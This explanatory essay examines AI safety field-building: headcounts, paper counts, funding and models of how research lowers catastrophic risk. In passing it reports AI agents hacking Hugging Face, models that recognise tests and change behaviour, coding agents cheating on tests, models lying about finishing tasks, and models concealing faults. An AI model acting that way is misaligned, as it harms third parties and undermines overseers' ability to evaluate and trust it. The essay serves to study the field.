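# Returns to field-building in AI safety and how a larger research community might lower risk

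## What field-building in AI safety is and how large the field has become

Field-building in AI safety is work that increases the number, skill or productivity of the people trying to prevent catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Field-builders teach courses, organise events, run fellowships and shared offices, and give grants. Most of them do little safety research themselves. They expect the people they bring in to lower the risk by finding ways to make AI systems safer, or by persuading companies and governments to handle those systems more carefully.

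Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until its answers and actions score well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and then test the result. A model that scores well may still have learned something its developer did not want, which matters more as companies let models act for long stretches with access to real computer systems. Researchers worry that a very capable model could slip out of human control, or that people could use one to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. In July 2026, in a small case of agents getting out of hand, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that OpenAI called in two outside organisations to analyse the breach. One of them, the research group Redwood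 Research, relies largely on grants from a funder of field-building.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that the high average scores rewarded in ordinary AI research are an inadequate standard when the aim is to rule out disasters. A system that behaves well 99.9% of the time may hide a catastrophe in the remaining 0.1%, nobody can run the catastrophe as an experiment, and a capable model may conceal its faults during testing. The paper also distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. "AI safety" is the broad effort to prevent harm from AI systems through technical means, company procedures and public rules. "AI alignment" is the narrower technical problem of keeping the goals and behaviour of highly capable systems compatible with human values.

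*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces these ideas to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned them into an engineering agenda, with problems such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task. Much of the early motivation came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the field at a few dozen full-time people in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025.

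### What field-builders do

Many newcomers start with a course. BlueDot Impact, founded in 2021, runs courses on AI safety and helps its students look for jobs. It has seven staff and has reached more than 7,000 people.

Those who want to do research often go on to a fellowship such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with established ones for a few months of supervised work. MATS started as a part-time project run by Stanford students. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) runs a three-month fellowship for people seeking policy jobs, and a single round has drawn thousands of applications. University groups, such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, recruit people even earlier, though 80,000 Hours warns that these groups can collapse quickly without strong organisers. Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, California, helps people from different organisations meet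 collaborators and hear about openings. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides much of the funding for these efforts. Most of its own money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna.

These programmes mostly train researchers. Constellation and Kairos, an organisation that supports university groups, estimate that about 2,000 AI safety research fellows will train in 2026, compared with roughly 300 fellows of other kinds. IAPS drew thousands of applicants for its fellowship, but only a few qualified applicants for a job helping to run it.

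### Counting people

The field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each equal to one person working full time), according to the most detailed headcount, from September 2025. About 600 are in technical research, which involves making AI systems behave as intended and measuring whether they do. The other 500 work on governance, policy and advocacy. The same author estimated that the field had 400 FTEs in 2022, 300 of them technical.

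The compiler searched for AI safety organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then visited their websites and guessed how many staff worked on safety, using team pages, LinkedIn and published output. The technical list has 70 entries, 54 of which date from 2021 or later. A curve fitted to the years 2010 to 2025 shows technical staff growing by 21% a year and technical organisations by 24%.

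The 21% annual growth estimate is probably too low. The compiler assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it is now, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety staff in 2010, the year it was founded. This inflates the early numbers and makes growth look slower. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field, compared with about 50 in the model. The two headline estimates imply faster growth of about 26% a year for technical staff between 2022 and 2025, and 40% a year for the field as a whole.

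But the headline estimates are also flawed, because the first list missed some organisations that the later one includes. In 2022 the same author published a growth model that predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, while the new list had 620 (604 in a second version). Part of that gap is real growth, and part comes from the earlier omissions. The estimate for 2016, for instance, rose from under 50 in the first list to over 100 in the new one. Another reader took these upward revisions at face value and estimated that the true number in 2025 might be one and a half to two times the published one.

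Other critics also argued that the list undercounts the field. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley pointed out that it covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, while much safety research happens elsewhere, especially in universities. Many Chinese groups were missing. The list gave his own centre 10 FTEs, but he would have said 18. It also overcounted in places. One research group appeared twice, and a staff member at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people credited to it worked on the relevant risks. The compiler accepted most of these criticisms and agreed that the list really measures staff at safety organisations.

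The list's largest gap is probably at the AI companies. For technical safety, it has 15 people at OpenAI, 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made her own rough count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Around 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI. Using her number instead of the list's would add well over 250 people to the field's total. It would also add uncertainty, because her column groups very different teams under one undefined heading, and a company may count work as safety that an outside researcher would not.

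According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 of the people BlueDot has reached now have full-time AI safety roles. If the whole field had only 1,100 people in 2025, BlueDot's former students would make up almost all of it, which is hard to believe. Either the field is considerably larger or "AI safety role" is defined broadly here, and probably both are true. The 1,100 is best treated as a minimum, and the true figure for 2025 could easily be 1,500 or more. There seems to be no comparable headcount for 2026. The 2,000 research fellows expected that year outnumber everyone on the 2025 list, but fellowships last only months, so they will add far fewer than 2,000 researcher-years, and some fellows will leave the field afterwards.

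### Counting papers

Counting published papers measures the field's size without relying on guesses from team pages. Two recent counts used language models to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at leading conferences and identify those on AI safety. One covers the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026. The other, in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), covers those three and seven other venues in general AI, language processing and AI ethics from 2020 to 2025.

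| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers, ten venues (Silva) | Share of accepted papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | – | – |

The two counts match closely, but they are not fully independent. More than half of the papers in Silva's collection come from the same three conferences. Both counts also sort papers into nearly the same four classes (safety, ethics, reliability and everything else) and use models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so they are likely to share mistakes. However, Silva reran a sample with a model from a different family, and the two models agreed on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics.

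Both counts centre the safety class on highly capable systems and on misalignment, which leaves out most work on making narrow systems reliable, but Silva's definition is stricter. Silva defines the class as research on aligning, interpreting or securing such systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. The model then rates how central safety is to each paper, and Silva drops those where it is a side note, which cut 3,172 candidates to 2,182. The three-conference count also rates centrality but keeps every paper. The effect shows in topics such as adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs designed to fool a model. The three-conference count has 298 papers on it, while Silva has 127 from more than three times as many venues, though over fewer years.

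The field looks very different under a broader definition. Roytburg and Miller searched papers published at twelve venues from 2020 to 2025 for safety and ethics keywords, checked the matches with a language model, and found 2,874 papers purely on safety. Their definition includes robustness, uncertainty and explainability for AI systems of all kinds. When Silva looked up 1,882 of their safety papers, only 27% were in Silva's own safety class. Most of the rest were classed under reliability or general machine learning.

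Both definitions are reasonable. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, defend the broad one after reviewing 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that ended in November 2023. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, not human extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that tying "safety" to existential risk excludes people who do useful work for other reasons. But the narrow definition is better for judging whether field-building lowers the chance of catastrophe, and even it may be too broad. Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's count, 72% deal with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or training models to be aligned. Only 28 are about biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, models that scheme or deceive, or control, which means constraining the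 harm a model can do.

Silva goes too far in taking this as a sign that the field neglects the catastrophes it invokes. Much of the work on control and dangerous capabilities appears in workshop papers, preprints and company reports, which the count leaves out, and interpretability may turn out to matter a great deal for detecting deception. Still, the conference totals measure how far mainstream machine learning has taken up safety topics, and the 28 papers show that those totals can't be used as a tally of effort against catastrophe.

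### Counting money

Funding has lately grown faster than staff. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported commitments of $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) put the funder's giving across all causes at over $1 billion in 2025, so AI safety received roughly a third of the total that year, and its share will be nearer half in 2026.

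Individual grants have grown too. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research is expected to receive more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving says it is moving quickly partly because its staff think transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, may be only a few years away.

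Other funders are also giving more. The amounts in a public list of AI safety funders from mid-2026 add up to about $550 million for 2025 and close to $1.8 billion expected for 2026, though both totals involve guesswork and some double counting. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, accounts for perhaps $350 million of the 2026 total, and the OpenAI Foundation, which gave the field nothing in 2025, accounts for about $250 million.

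Far larger sums may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Little of this is available yet, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) adds that the pledges are not binding and that their value moves with the share price.

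Not all of this money is for AI safety, because the donors also care about global health, animal welfare and other causes. Smith cites an estimate that the new philanthropic assets from Anthropic and OpenAI total $370 billion, enough for about $40 billion a year across all causes. *AI safety philanthropic capital* models how much might reach the field and estimates $6.84 billion a year for safety strictly defined, but the result depends on when the owners can sell, how fast they pay out and which causes they choose. Even a fraction of that would far exceed the field's present income. It would also make that income depend on the success of companies whose products safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise.

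By one estimate from spring 2026, between 30 and 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants for a living. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth.

### How much of the growth came from field-building

80,000 Hours thinks the AI safety field would be much smaller without active recruitment, and most people in the field credit a particular programme when Coefficient Giving surveys them. But the field might still have grown a good deal without field-building. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within months AI was on front pages and being discussed in parliaments. By 2023, a young machine-learning researcher could hear that these systems might be dangerous without joining a fellowship. 80,000 Hours grants that some of the growth came from this surge of interest.

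The paper counts suggest that public interest drove much of the growth. Safety's share of accepted papers rose slowly until 2023 and then almost tripled in a year, about when papers begun after ChatGPT's release would have come out; training programmes had started earlier. The three-conference count also records whether author affiliations or acknowledgements show a link to a known safety organisation, fellowship or funder. Such links appeared in 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be retrieved in 2026. Papers with a visible link therefore make up only about 15% of the increase. Field-building's true share must be higher, because this method misses people such as a student who took a BlueDot course and then joined an ordinary university laboratory.

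The headcount, by contrast, suggests that field-building drove the growth, because staff numbers began to climb quickly around 2020, before most people had used a chatbot. Many of the organisations on the list depend on grants, and Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that groups like Redwood Research clearly would not exist without philanthropy. But this measure is also biased. A list of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations is largely a list of what field-builders have built, and backdating today's staff to each founding year makes growth look earlier than it was. The most likely explanation is that field-building created most of the specialised organisations, while public interest and the arrival of models worth studying drew in most of the academics who now publish on safety topics. It is unknown how many of those academics would have come anyway.

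Counts of researchers, papers and dollars describe what goes into the field, and they would rise whether or not the work was helping to prevent a catastrophe. The field has grown perhaps thirtyfold since 2017, but over the same period AI systems have become far more capable and the companies building them have grown even faster than the field. Nobody has yet shown how much the first thousand people reduced the risk, or how much another thousand would.

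## The routes by which research could lower the risk

A research result lowers the risk of catastrophe only if someone who builds, sells or regulates AI acts differently because of it. Several conditions have to be met before that happens, and the value of another thousand researchers depends on which conditions are currently unmet.

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a simple model of what has to change. Each AI developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built or released, and a "safety range", which extends up to the most powerful system it could build or release safely. If the frontier moves beyond the range, the developer may lose control of its systems.

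### Three factors that keep the frontier inside the range

Carlsmith names three factors that decide whether this happens. Safety progress is the ability to extend the range of capabilities that can be developed safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much danger a given step involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak torch for finding it, and they need the patience to stand still until the slime has melted.

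Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's frontier stands at 55 on some scale of capability and its safety range ends at 60. If the frontier advances by 10 points a year and research extends the range by 6, the frontier passes the end of the range after 15 months. Either extending the range by 8 points a year or slowing the frontier's advance to 8 would increase this to 30 months. At the original rates, a developer that overestimated its range by 5 points would carry on for 15 months after passing the actual limit, when the danger began.

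Each developer has its own frontier and range, and one company's caution does not stop another from going too far. Published research, shared tests and common rules can help all of them.

The model is deliberately crude. Commenting on Carlsmith's next essay, *AI for AI safety* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that most interventions move both the frontier and the range, so there is little reason to treat them separately. He also pointed out that "safety range" could mean two things. It could mean what a company could handle if it followed the best current understanding perfectly, which he thinks no company of more than about ten people has ever done in a new field. Or it could mean what the company could handle given how well it can actually coordinate its staff. Carlsmith replied that he had tried more complicated versions and preferred the simple one. Wentworth's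 distinction matters a lot for field-building because publishing a new method raises only what a perfectly run company could handle, and the real range doesn't change until someone uses the method.

Research also cannot change how hard the problem is. Carlsmith treats the difficulty as a fact of nature that nobody yet knows, and writes the chance of avoiding disaster as a sum over the possible versions of the problem:

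P(avoiding disaster) = Σ P(version *i*) × P(people cope with version *i*)

Safety work can raise only the second term, and it probably raises it most for problems of moderate difficulty. If ordinary product testing would make advanced AI safe, another thousand researchers would change little. If the problem were far beyond human researchers, they would find few technical solutions, although they might still persuade people to stop developing advanced AI.

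Each of the three factors gives research a direct route to lower risk, and there are two indirect routes as well.

| Route | What has to happen, in order |
| --- | --- |
| Safety methods | Someone finds a method; it works on stronger models; developers can afford it; they adopt it |
| Risk evaluation | A test picks up a danger; the people in charge believe the result; they change a decision because of it |
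| Capability restraint | Evidence of danger reaches people able to slow development; they act on it |
| Expert staff | People gain the expertise; governments and companies hire them; their advice changes decisions |
| Groundwork for AI systems | People develop methods and ways of checking them; AI systems extend the methods; people can tell whether the results are sound |

### Finding a method that developers will use

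Researchers disagree about where useful methods can be found. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* sets out two positions. The first is that studying problems such as deception takes the most advanced models and the computing power to run them, so the important work happens inside the leading companies. The second is that models far behind the frontier are good enough, and universities and non-profits can do the work if they have open models, good theory and time. The value of a new recruit depends on which position is right. Under the first, the number of useful researchers depends heavily on how many people the leading companies employ or let in, while under the second almost any competent group can contribute.

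A safety method developed on a small model must also work on a large one. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* makes this a condition of any practical solution, along with keeping the system useful enough to compete with less safe ones. Whether a method will work on larger future models is hard to check, because nobody can experiment on a model that does not exist yet. Researchers can test the method across the sizes of model they have, but a more capable system may get around it in a way that earlier ones could not.

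The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines the term as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned rather than unaligned. That cost might be money, delay or lost performance. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them to coordinate, and reducing it, for instance by making existing algorithms easier to align. Additional technical researchers can help directly with reducing the tax, but getting developers to accept it is mostly a job for people who understand companies and governments.

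Some safety methods have a negative tax, meaning that they improve the product, so companies adopt them voluntarily. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. No law requires RLHF, but a company that didn't use it would have a worse product. Gleave wants safety researchers to aim for methods like this because no widespread international regulation forces companies to use safety methods. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, is more optimistic and argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools.

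Rinehart's argument works well for faults that customers notice, such as a coding agent that cheats on its tests, but less well for the faults that matter most here. Customers may never notice a benefit from a safeguard against a rare catastrophe, so they have little reason to pay for it. Even when buyers want safety, they may be unable to reward it. Gleave thinks many people would accept a slightly less capable model if it did not lie about having finished a task, but they cannot see how models compare on this. Evaluation researchers could make adoption more likely by publishing such comparisons.

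Adoption also takes a lot of work, even for a willing company. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists what Anthropic had to do to deploy filters against weapons-related misuse, including building them into live products, keeping them cheap, handling complaints and getting partner companies to run them too. And one company's adoption may not be enough. Gleave notes that for many risks the world is only as safe as its least safe model, because people who want to misuse AI will look for the one with the weakest safeguards.

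### Getting from a test result to a decision

Tests for dangerous capabilities reduce risk only by changing what people do. They can understate the danger if the testers do not draw out everything a model can do. The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the International AI Safety Report found that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A clean result could then mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test.

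People may still disagree about a risk after a test detects something. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that one risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single "risk line". The line would have had to come early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments.

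The usual plan for turning a result into a decision is to agree on the consequences in advance. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment piece on dangerous AI capabilities describes "tripwires", capabilities that could pose serious catastrophic risks and would therefore trigger strong and possibly costly precautions. METR, a non-profit, develops tests for dangerous capabilities. Its policy director, Chris Painter, says in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that one common answer to what the tests are for is setting thresholds that trigger information security requirements.

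But a company may be less likely to accept a result when the consequences are larger. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that under Anthropic's earlier policy, crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly protections or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Outside testers would ease this conflict because they do not bear the cost of a pause, but they would still need access to the models, and somebody would have to act on their findings.

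### Getting people to slow down

Whether research leads to restraint depends heavily on who receives the evidence. In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith distinguishes individual restraint from collective restraint. A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to slow down and work on safety, or it can drop out of the race. Researchers need to convince only that company's leadership, but the lead lasts only until rivals catch up, and dropping out doesn't stop the other companies. Collective restraint can cover everyone, but it needs laws or treaties, and no international body has the authority over countries that a government has over its own companies. Carlsmith thinks widespread political will is the first and most central bottleneck.

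Evidence can shift political will by changing what each side expects to gain. Carlsmith gives the example of two countries that could race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). One government believes the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. It has good reason to rush if it expects its rival to rush. But if it expects the rival to hold back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so it may well prefer to hold back too. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary sees no such risk and may race whatever the other side does. Research would therefore have to convince both governments, and each would have to believe that the other was convinced.

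Carlsmith worries that restraint could still fail because of secret violations, countries that refuse to join, or clumsy rules that cause a backlash without making anyone safer. A slowdown does more good if researchers use the time to make progress on safety.

This route is hard to judge because evidence that changes nothing this year might matter a great deal after an accident. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, a METR staff member said one reason for the group's work is that political willingness may be much higher at some point, and people will then need informed advice on what to do with it. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a researcher whose reports have had no visible effect is wasting their time or preparing for that moment.

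### Two indirect routes

Some people who train in safety research will do more good in other jobs. Governance work often benefits from technical training and industry experience, which most people in governance lack, and 80,000 Hours mentions a move into governance as an option for technical researchers. An official who can read a test report can better judge whether to believe it, and an engineer who understands a safeguard can argue for keeping it when a product team wants to remove it. Expert staff therefore reduce risk mainly by strengthening the other routes, a contribution that counts of safety papers don't include.

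The other indirect route is to prepare methods for AI systems to take further. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith argues that if AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on slow and scarce humans, the humans will probably run out of time unless development slows. Today's researchers could then matter most for the experiments, tools and checks they hand on. But some people, as *AI for AI safety* acknowledges, expect AI labour to remain unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment, so they think humans must do the hardest part themselves.

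### Why the links multiply

A method that nobody adopts prevents nothing, however good it is. For a safety method to work, all four of its links have to hold, and the chance of this is a product:

P(success) = P(found) × P(works on stronger models) × P(affordable) × P(adopted)

Each probability assumes that the earlier links have held. If all four were 50%, to use an invented figure, the chance of success would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If doubling the number of researchers gave the field two independent attempts at finding a method instead of one, the chance of finding one would rise to 75%, and the chance of success to about 9%.

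Next, suppose that developers are reluctant and the chance of adoption is only 5%. Doubling the number of researchers then raises the chance of success from about 0.6% to 0.9%. Even if the researchers were certain to find a method, the chance of success would be only 1.25%. With the original number of researchers, raising the chance of adoption from 5% to 30% would bring the chance of success to 3.75%. That is the same 25-point increase that the extra researchers added to the chance of discovery.

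| Invented example | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| All four links at 50% | 6.25% |
| Same, with twice the researchers | 9.4% |
| Adoption at 5%, other links at 50% | 0.6% |
| Same, with twice the researchers | 0.9% |
| Adoption raised to 30%, original number of researchers | 3.75% |

This arithmetic is too pessimistic if the field pursues many methods at once. If each method independently has a 6.25% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 48% with ten methods and over 70% with twenty, which is a strong argument for a larger field. But the methods are unlikely to be independent, because they all need the same few companies to adopt them. If there were only a 5% chance that those companies would adopt any costly safeguard, the chance of success could not exceed 5%, however many methods the field had.

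The example also assumes that extra researchers only look for methods. In practice, some would make existing methods cheaper, and others would test models or advise governments. If doubling the field raised the probability of each of the four links from 50% to 60%, the chance of success would double to 13%. What new researchers work on can therefore matter as much as how many there are.

Success can be partial. A method that works on most models, or that half the companies adopt, still prevents some harm. Karnofsky rejects the idea that developers must either adopt dramatically better safety measures or face almost certain disaster, and he looks for marginal gains. The multiplication is most useful for finding the weakest step, and it gives a poor estimate of the total benefit.

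### Which link is weakest

Those who want to train many more people think finding methods is the main bottleneck. In their view, too few people are trying, promising questions go unstudied, and the other routes also lack trained people. If they are right, more attempts should produce more methods, as in the example with ten or twenty attempts.

People who expect progress to come from a few exceptional researchers also worry about discovery, but they doubt that adding researchers will solve the problem. They think the hard part is finding an idea that still works on systems much stronger than today's. If very few people can produce such an idea, another hundred ordinary attempts would barely change the odds of finding one, and field-builders should focus on finding and supporting those few people.

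People who argue for more time rely on the restraint route. They think that those able to slow AI development are not doing so, and that frontier models will pass the safety range before researchers finish their work. They would move effort from technical work to persuading governments and the public.

A fourth group looks at what happens after adoption. A developer with safer systems may decide to build more dangerous ones sooner, so research lowers the risk only if the developer keeps the gain in safety instead of using it to move faster. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* also warns that cautious companies may adopt new safety methods and slow down while reckless ones pull ahead. If either effect is large enough, safety research that developers adopt could raise the risk.

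Finally, some people expect AI systems to do most of the research, and they think preparation for this is the weakest part of the plan. They consider the number of human researchers less important than whether people can check the AI systems' work well enough to rely on it. Someone who needs three years of training might be ready too late to help with that.

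## The case for training many more people

The people who run the main training programmes want the field to grow many times over. BlueDot Impact estimates in *Startup studio* that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety, and believes the number must reach 100,000 by 2030 to avoid the worst outcomes. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the MATS fellowship, considers how to make the field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. MATS has grown from 15 scholars to 175 fellows, and according to the podcast *BlueDot Stories* it plans to grow tenfold again.

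Going from 2,000 people to 100,000 in five years means more than doubling every year. Kidd reports that applications for MATS fellowships grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. At 1.25-fold a year, the field would be about six times larger after eight years. Kidd's lower target, a tenfold increase in that time, would take growth of 1.33-fold a year, which is not far above the present trend. His upper target would require the number of working researchers to grow as fast as applications do now. BlueDot offers no calculation for its figure of 100,000, which is better read as a rough indication of scale than as an estimate.

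### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal, who funds training programmes at Coefficient Giving, gives the simplest version of the argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. You could spend a few weeks on safety research, or spend them persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of it. The friend's career is probably worth more than your few weeks of research, and if you then continue your own career, you have nearly doubled your lifetime impact.

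As Bergal says, this depends on how good your own research would have been and on how easy it is to persuade people of similar ability to join the field. She thinks persuasion works well, partly because 60% of the 329 people her team surveyed in 2023 listed a programme the team funds among their top four career influences.

80,000 Hours applies the argument to BlueDot, which has seven staff and has taught more than 7,000 students. Nearly 1,000 of those students now work full-time on AI safety. If the courses raised each one's chance of joining the field by 10 percentage points, BlueDot is responsible for about 100 of those careers. The table repeats the calculation for increases of 1 and 30 percentage points. The last column assumes, for illustration, that each person stays in the field for three years.

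| Rise in each person's chance of joining | Careers added | Careers per staff member | Years of work added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 10 | 1.4 | 30 |
| 10 points | 100 | 14 | 300 |
| 30 points | 300 | 43 | 900 |

Seven staff working for five years would put in 35 years of work, and BlueDot's team was smaller for much of that time. At 10 points, each year of staff time therefore produces more than eight years of safety work. At 1 point there is no multiplier, and the staff might as well have done the research themselves. We can't tell which row is right from the headline figures of 7,000 people and 1,000 jobs. We would also need to estimate what the students would have done without the course, which evaluations of training programmes try to do.

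80,000 Hours presents 10 percentage points as a cautious guess, and it is cautious in one respect, because the calculation covers only the people who found jobs. If the courses had raised the chances of all 7,000 people by 10 points, they would account for 700 careers.

The figure of 1,000 is less conservative. A job advertisement from BlueDot Impact also cited about 1,000 graduates, but it described them as having "high-impact jobs" and included people trained in biosecurity. If only half work on AI safety, every result in the table halves. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that its calculation leaves out graduates who will join the field later, graduates who will leave it, and the work of course facilitators who are not on staff.

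Even a correct average would be a poor guide to how much the next hire would add. BlueDot Impact's *About us* now lists more than 10,000 people trained and a team of 20, which it plans to expand to 50 within a year. That is about 500 people trained per staff member, down from 1,000 in the older figures. Some of the newer staff run grants and in-person programmes, which may do more for each person than an online course. But the first few staff reached people who were already looking for a course like this, and the fiftieth may find it much harder to reach someone whose career they can change.

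### Whether the field could use them

BlueDot Impact says AI is advancing faster than the safety workforce is growing, and calls this gap "the most dangerous mismatch of our time". 80,000 Hours says the AI industry is outgrowing the safety field in both staff and money. Kidd estimates that the leading companies grow two- to threefold a year. If the companies double each year and the safety field grows by 40%, the number of safety workers per company employee falls by 30% a year.

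This argument is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. Once somebody discovers a training method, any number of companies can copy it, so the number of people looking for methods need not grow as fast as the industry. Testing work does grow with the industry, because each new model needs its own tests. More companies also mean more people to persuade and more products for governments to understand.

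New recruits would need useful work, and Kidd thinks plenty of research programmes could absorb them. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) gives him some support. Researchers rated topics in AI reliability and security on how much solving them would reduce severe harm, and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Of the 53 who responded, 52 gave at least one topic a high score on both. But only about a tenth of those invited took part, and the survey team had found most of them through their publications on these same topics, so they were probably inclined to rate their own field favourably.

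Training also has to produce useful work before transformative AI arrives. Kairos, which runs the part-time research programme SPAR, once estimated that its best participants took one to three years to start doing useful work. That would be too slow if transformative AI were two years away. In an announcement of $50 million in new funding, Kairos (2026) now puts the delay at five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to people feeling more urgency and being quicker to leave university or a well-paid job. The estimate covers only the most promising participants, roughly the top tenth in SPAR's case. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and Kairos says the number of strong applicants also rose, though more slowly.

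Some people fear that such rapid growth would lower the quality of the field. Kidd replies that funders and advanced programmes can keep their standards high, and that a larger field could do more good in total even if the average researcher were weaker. A critic in the comments on Kidd's essay objected that some people who are turned away stay and press for lower standards, or learn to imitate what selectors look for, which makes good candidates harder to recognise. Kidd pointed out that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and only 4.3% in summer 2025. The critic answered that acceptance rates should be expected to fall as more people apply. I think the critic is right, because the drop shows that demand has grown but can't by itself show that the people accepted are better.

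### The jobs that few programmes train people for

*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, published by Kairos and Constellation in April 2026, counts 2,000 research fellows, possibly as many as 2,500, from about 20 programmes, including some in policy research. It counts another 300 fellows from seven programmes, spread across journalism, communications, entrepreneurship, university organising and jobs in American and European policy. In both totals, a student doing a few hours a week online counts as much as someone working full-time in Berkeley.

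According to Kairos and Constellation, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A vacancy for a programme manager or chief of staff may attract hundreds of applications, but no more than five from people who are competent, committed and familiar with AI safety. Researchers can take a course, a bootcamp and a fellowship or two, each of which gives employers some evidence of their ability. People who are good at running things have no similar route into the field. Kairos and Constellation estimate that the existing programmes lead to only five to ten field-building hires a year.

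Field-building therefore lacks the staff to expand. Bergal thinks many recent hires at research and policy organisations could found or help lead a training organisation, and would do more good there. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told her he didn't know how many of them could do this, but that those who could should strongly consider it.

A May 2026 appeal from Coefficient Giving's AI team, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, makes a similar case for more grantmakers. It estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in their first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander was sceptical. He could name five organisations that could use another $10 million, and he complained that funders plead for staff and then reject thousands of bright applicants. The appeal's author replied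 that new graduates had done the job well, though another commenter noted that those graduates had all been to Harvard or Oxford.

The shortage in operations is specifically of people who can both manage a research programme and judge which projects matter. Kidd says MATS hires about 2% of applicants for its operations jobs, and that work such as finance, law and human resources often needs no special knowledge of AI safety. Kairos and Constellation agree that organisations can fill those jobs from outside the field.

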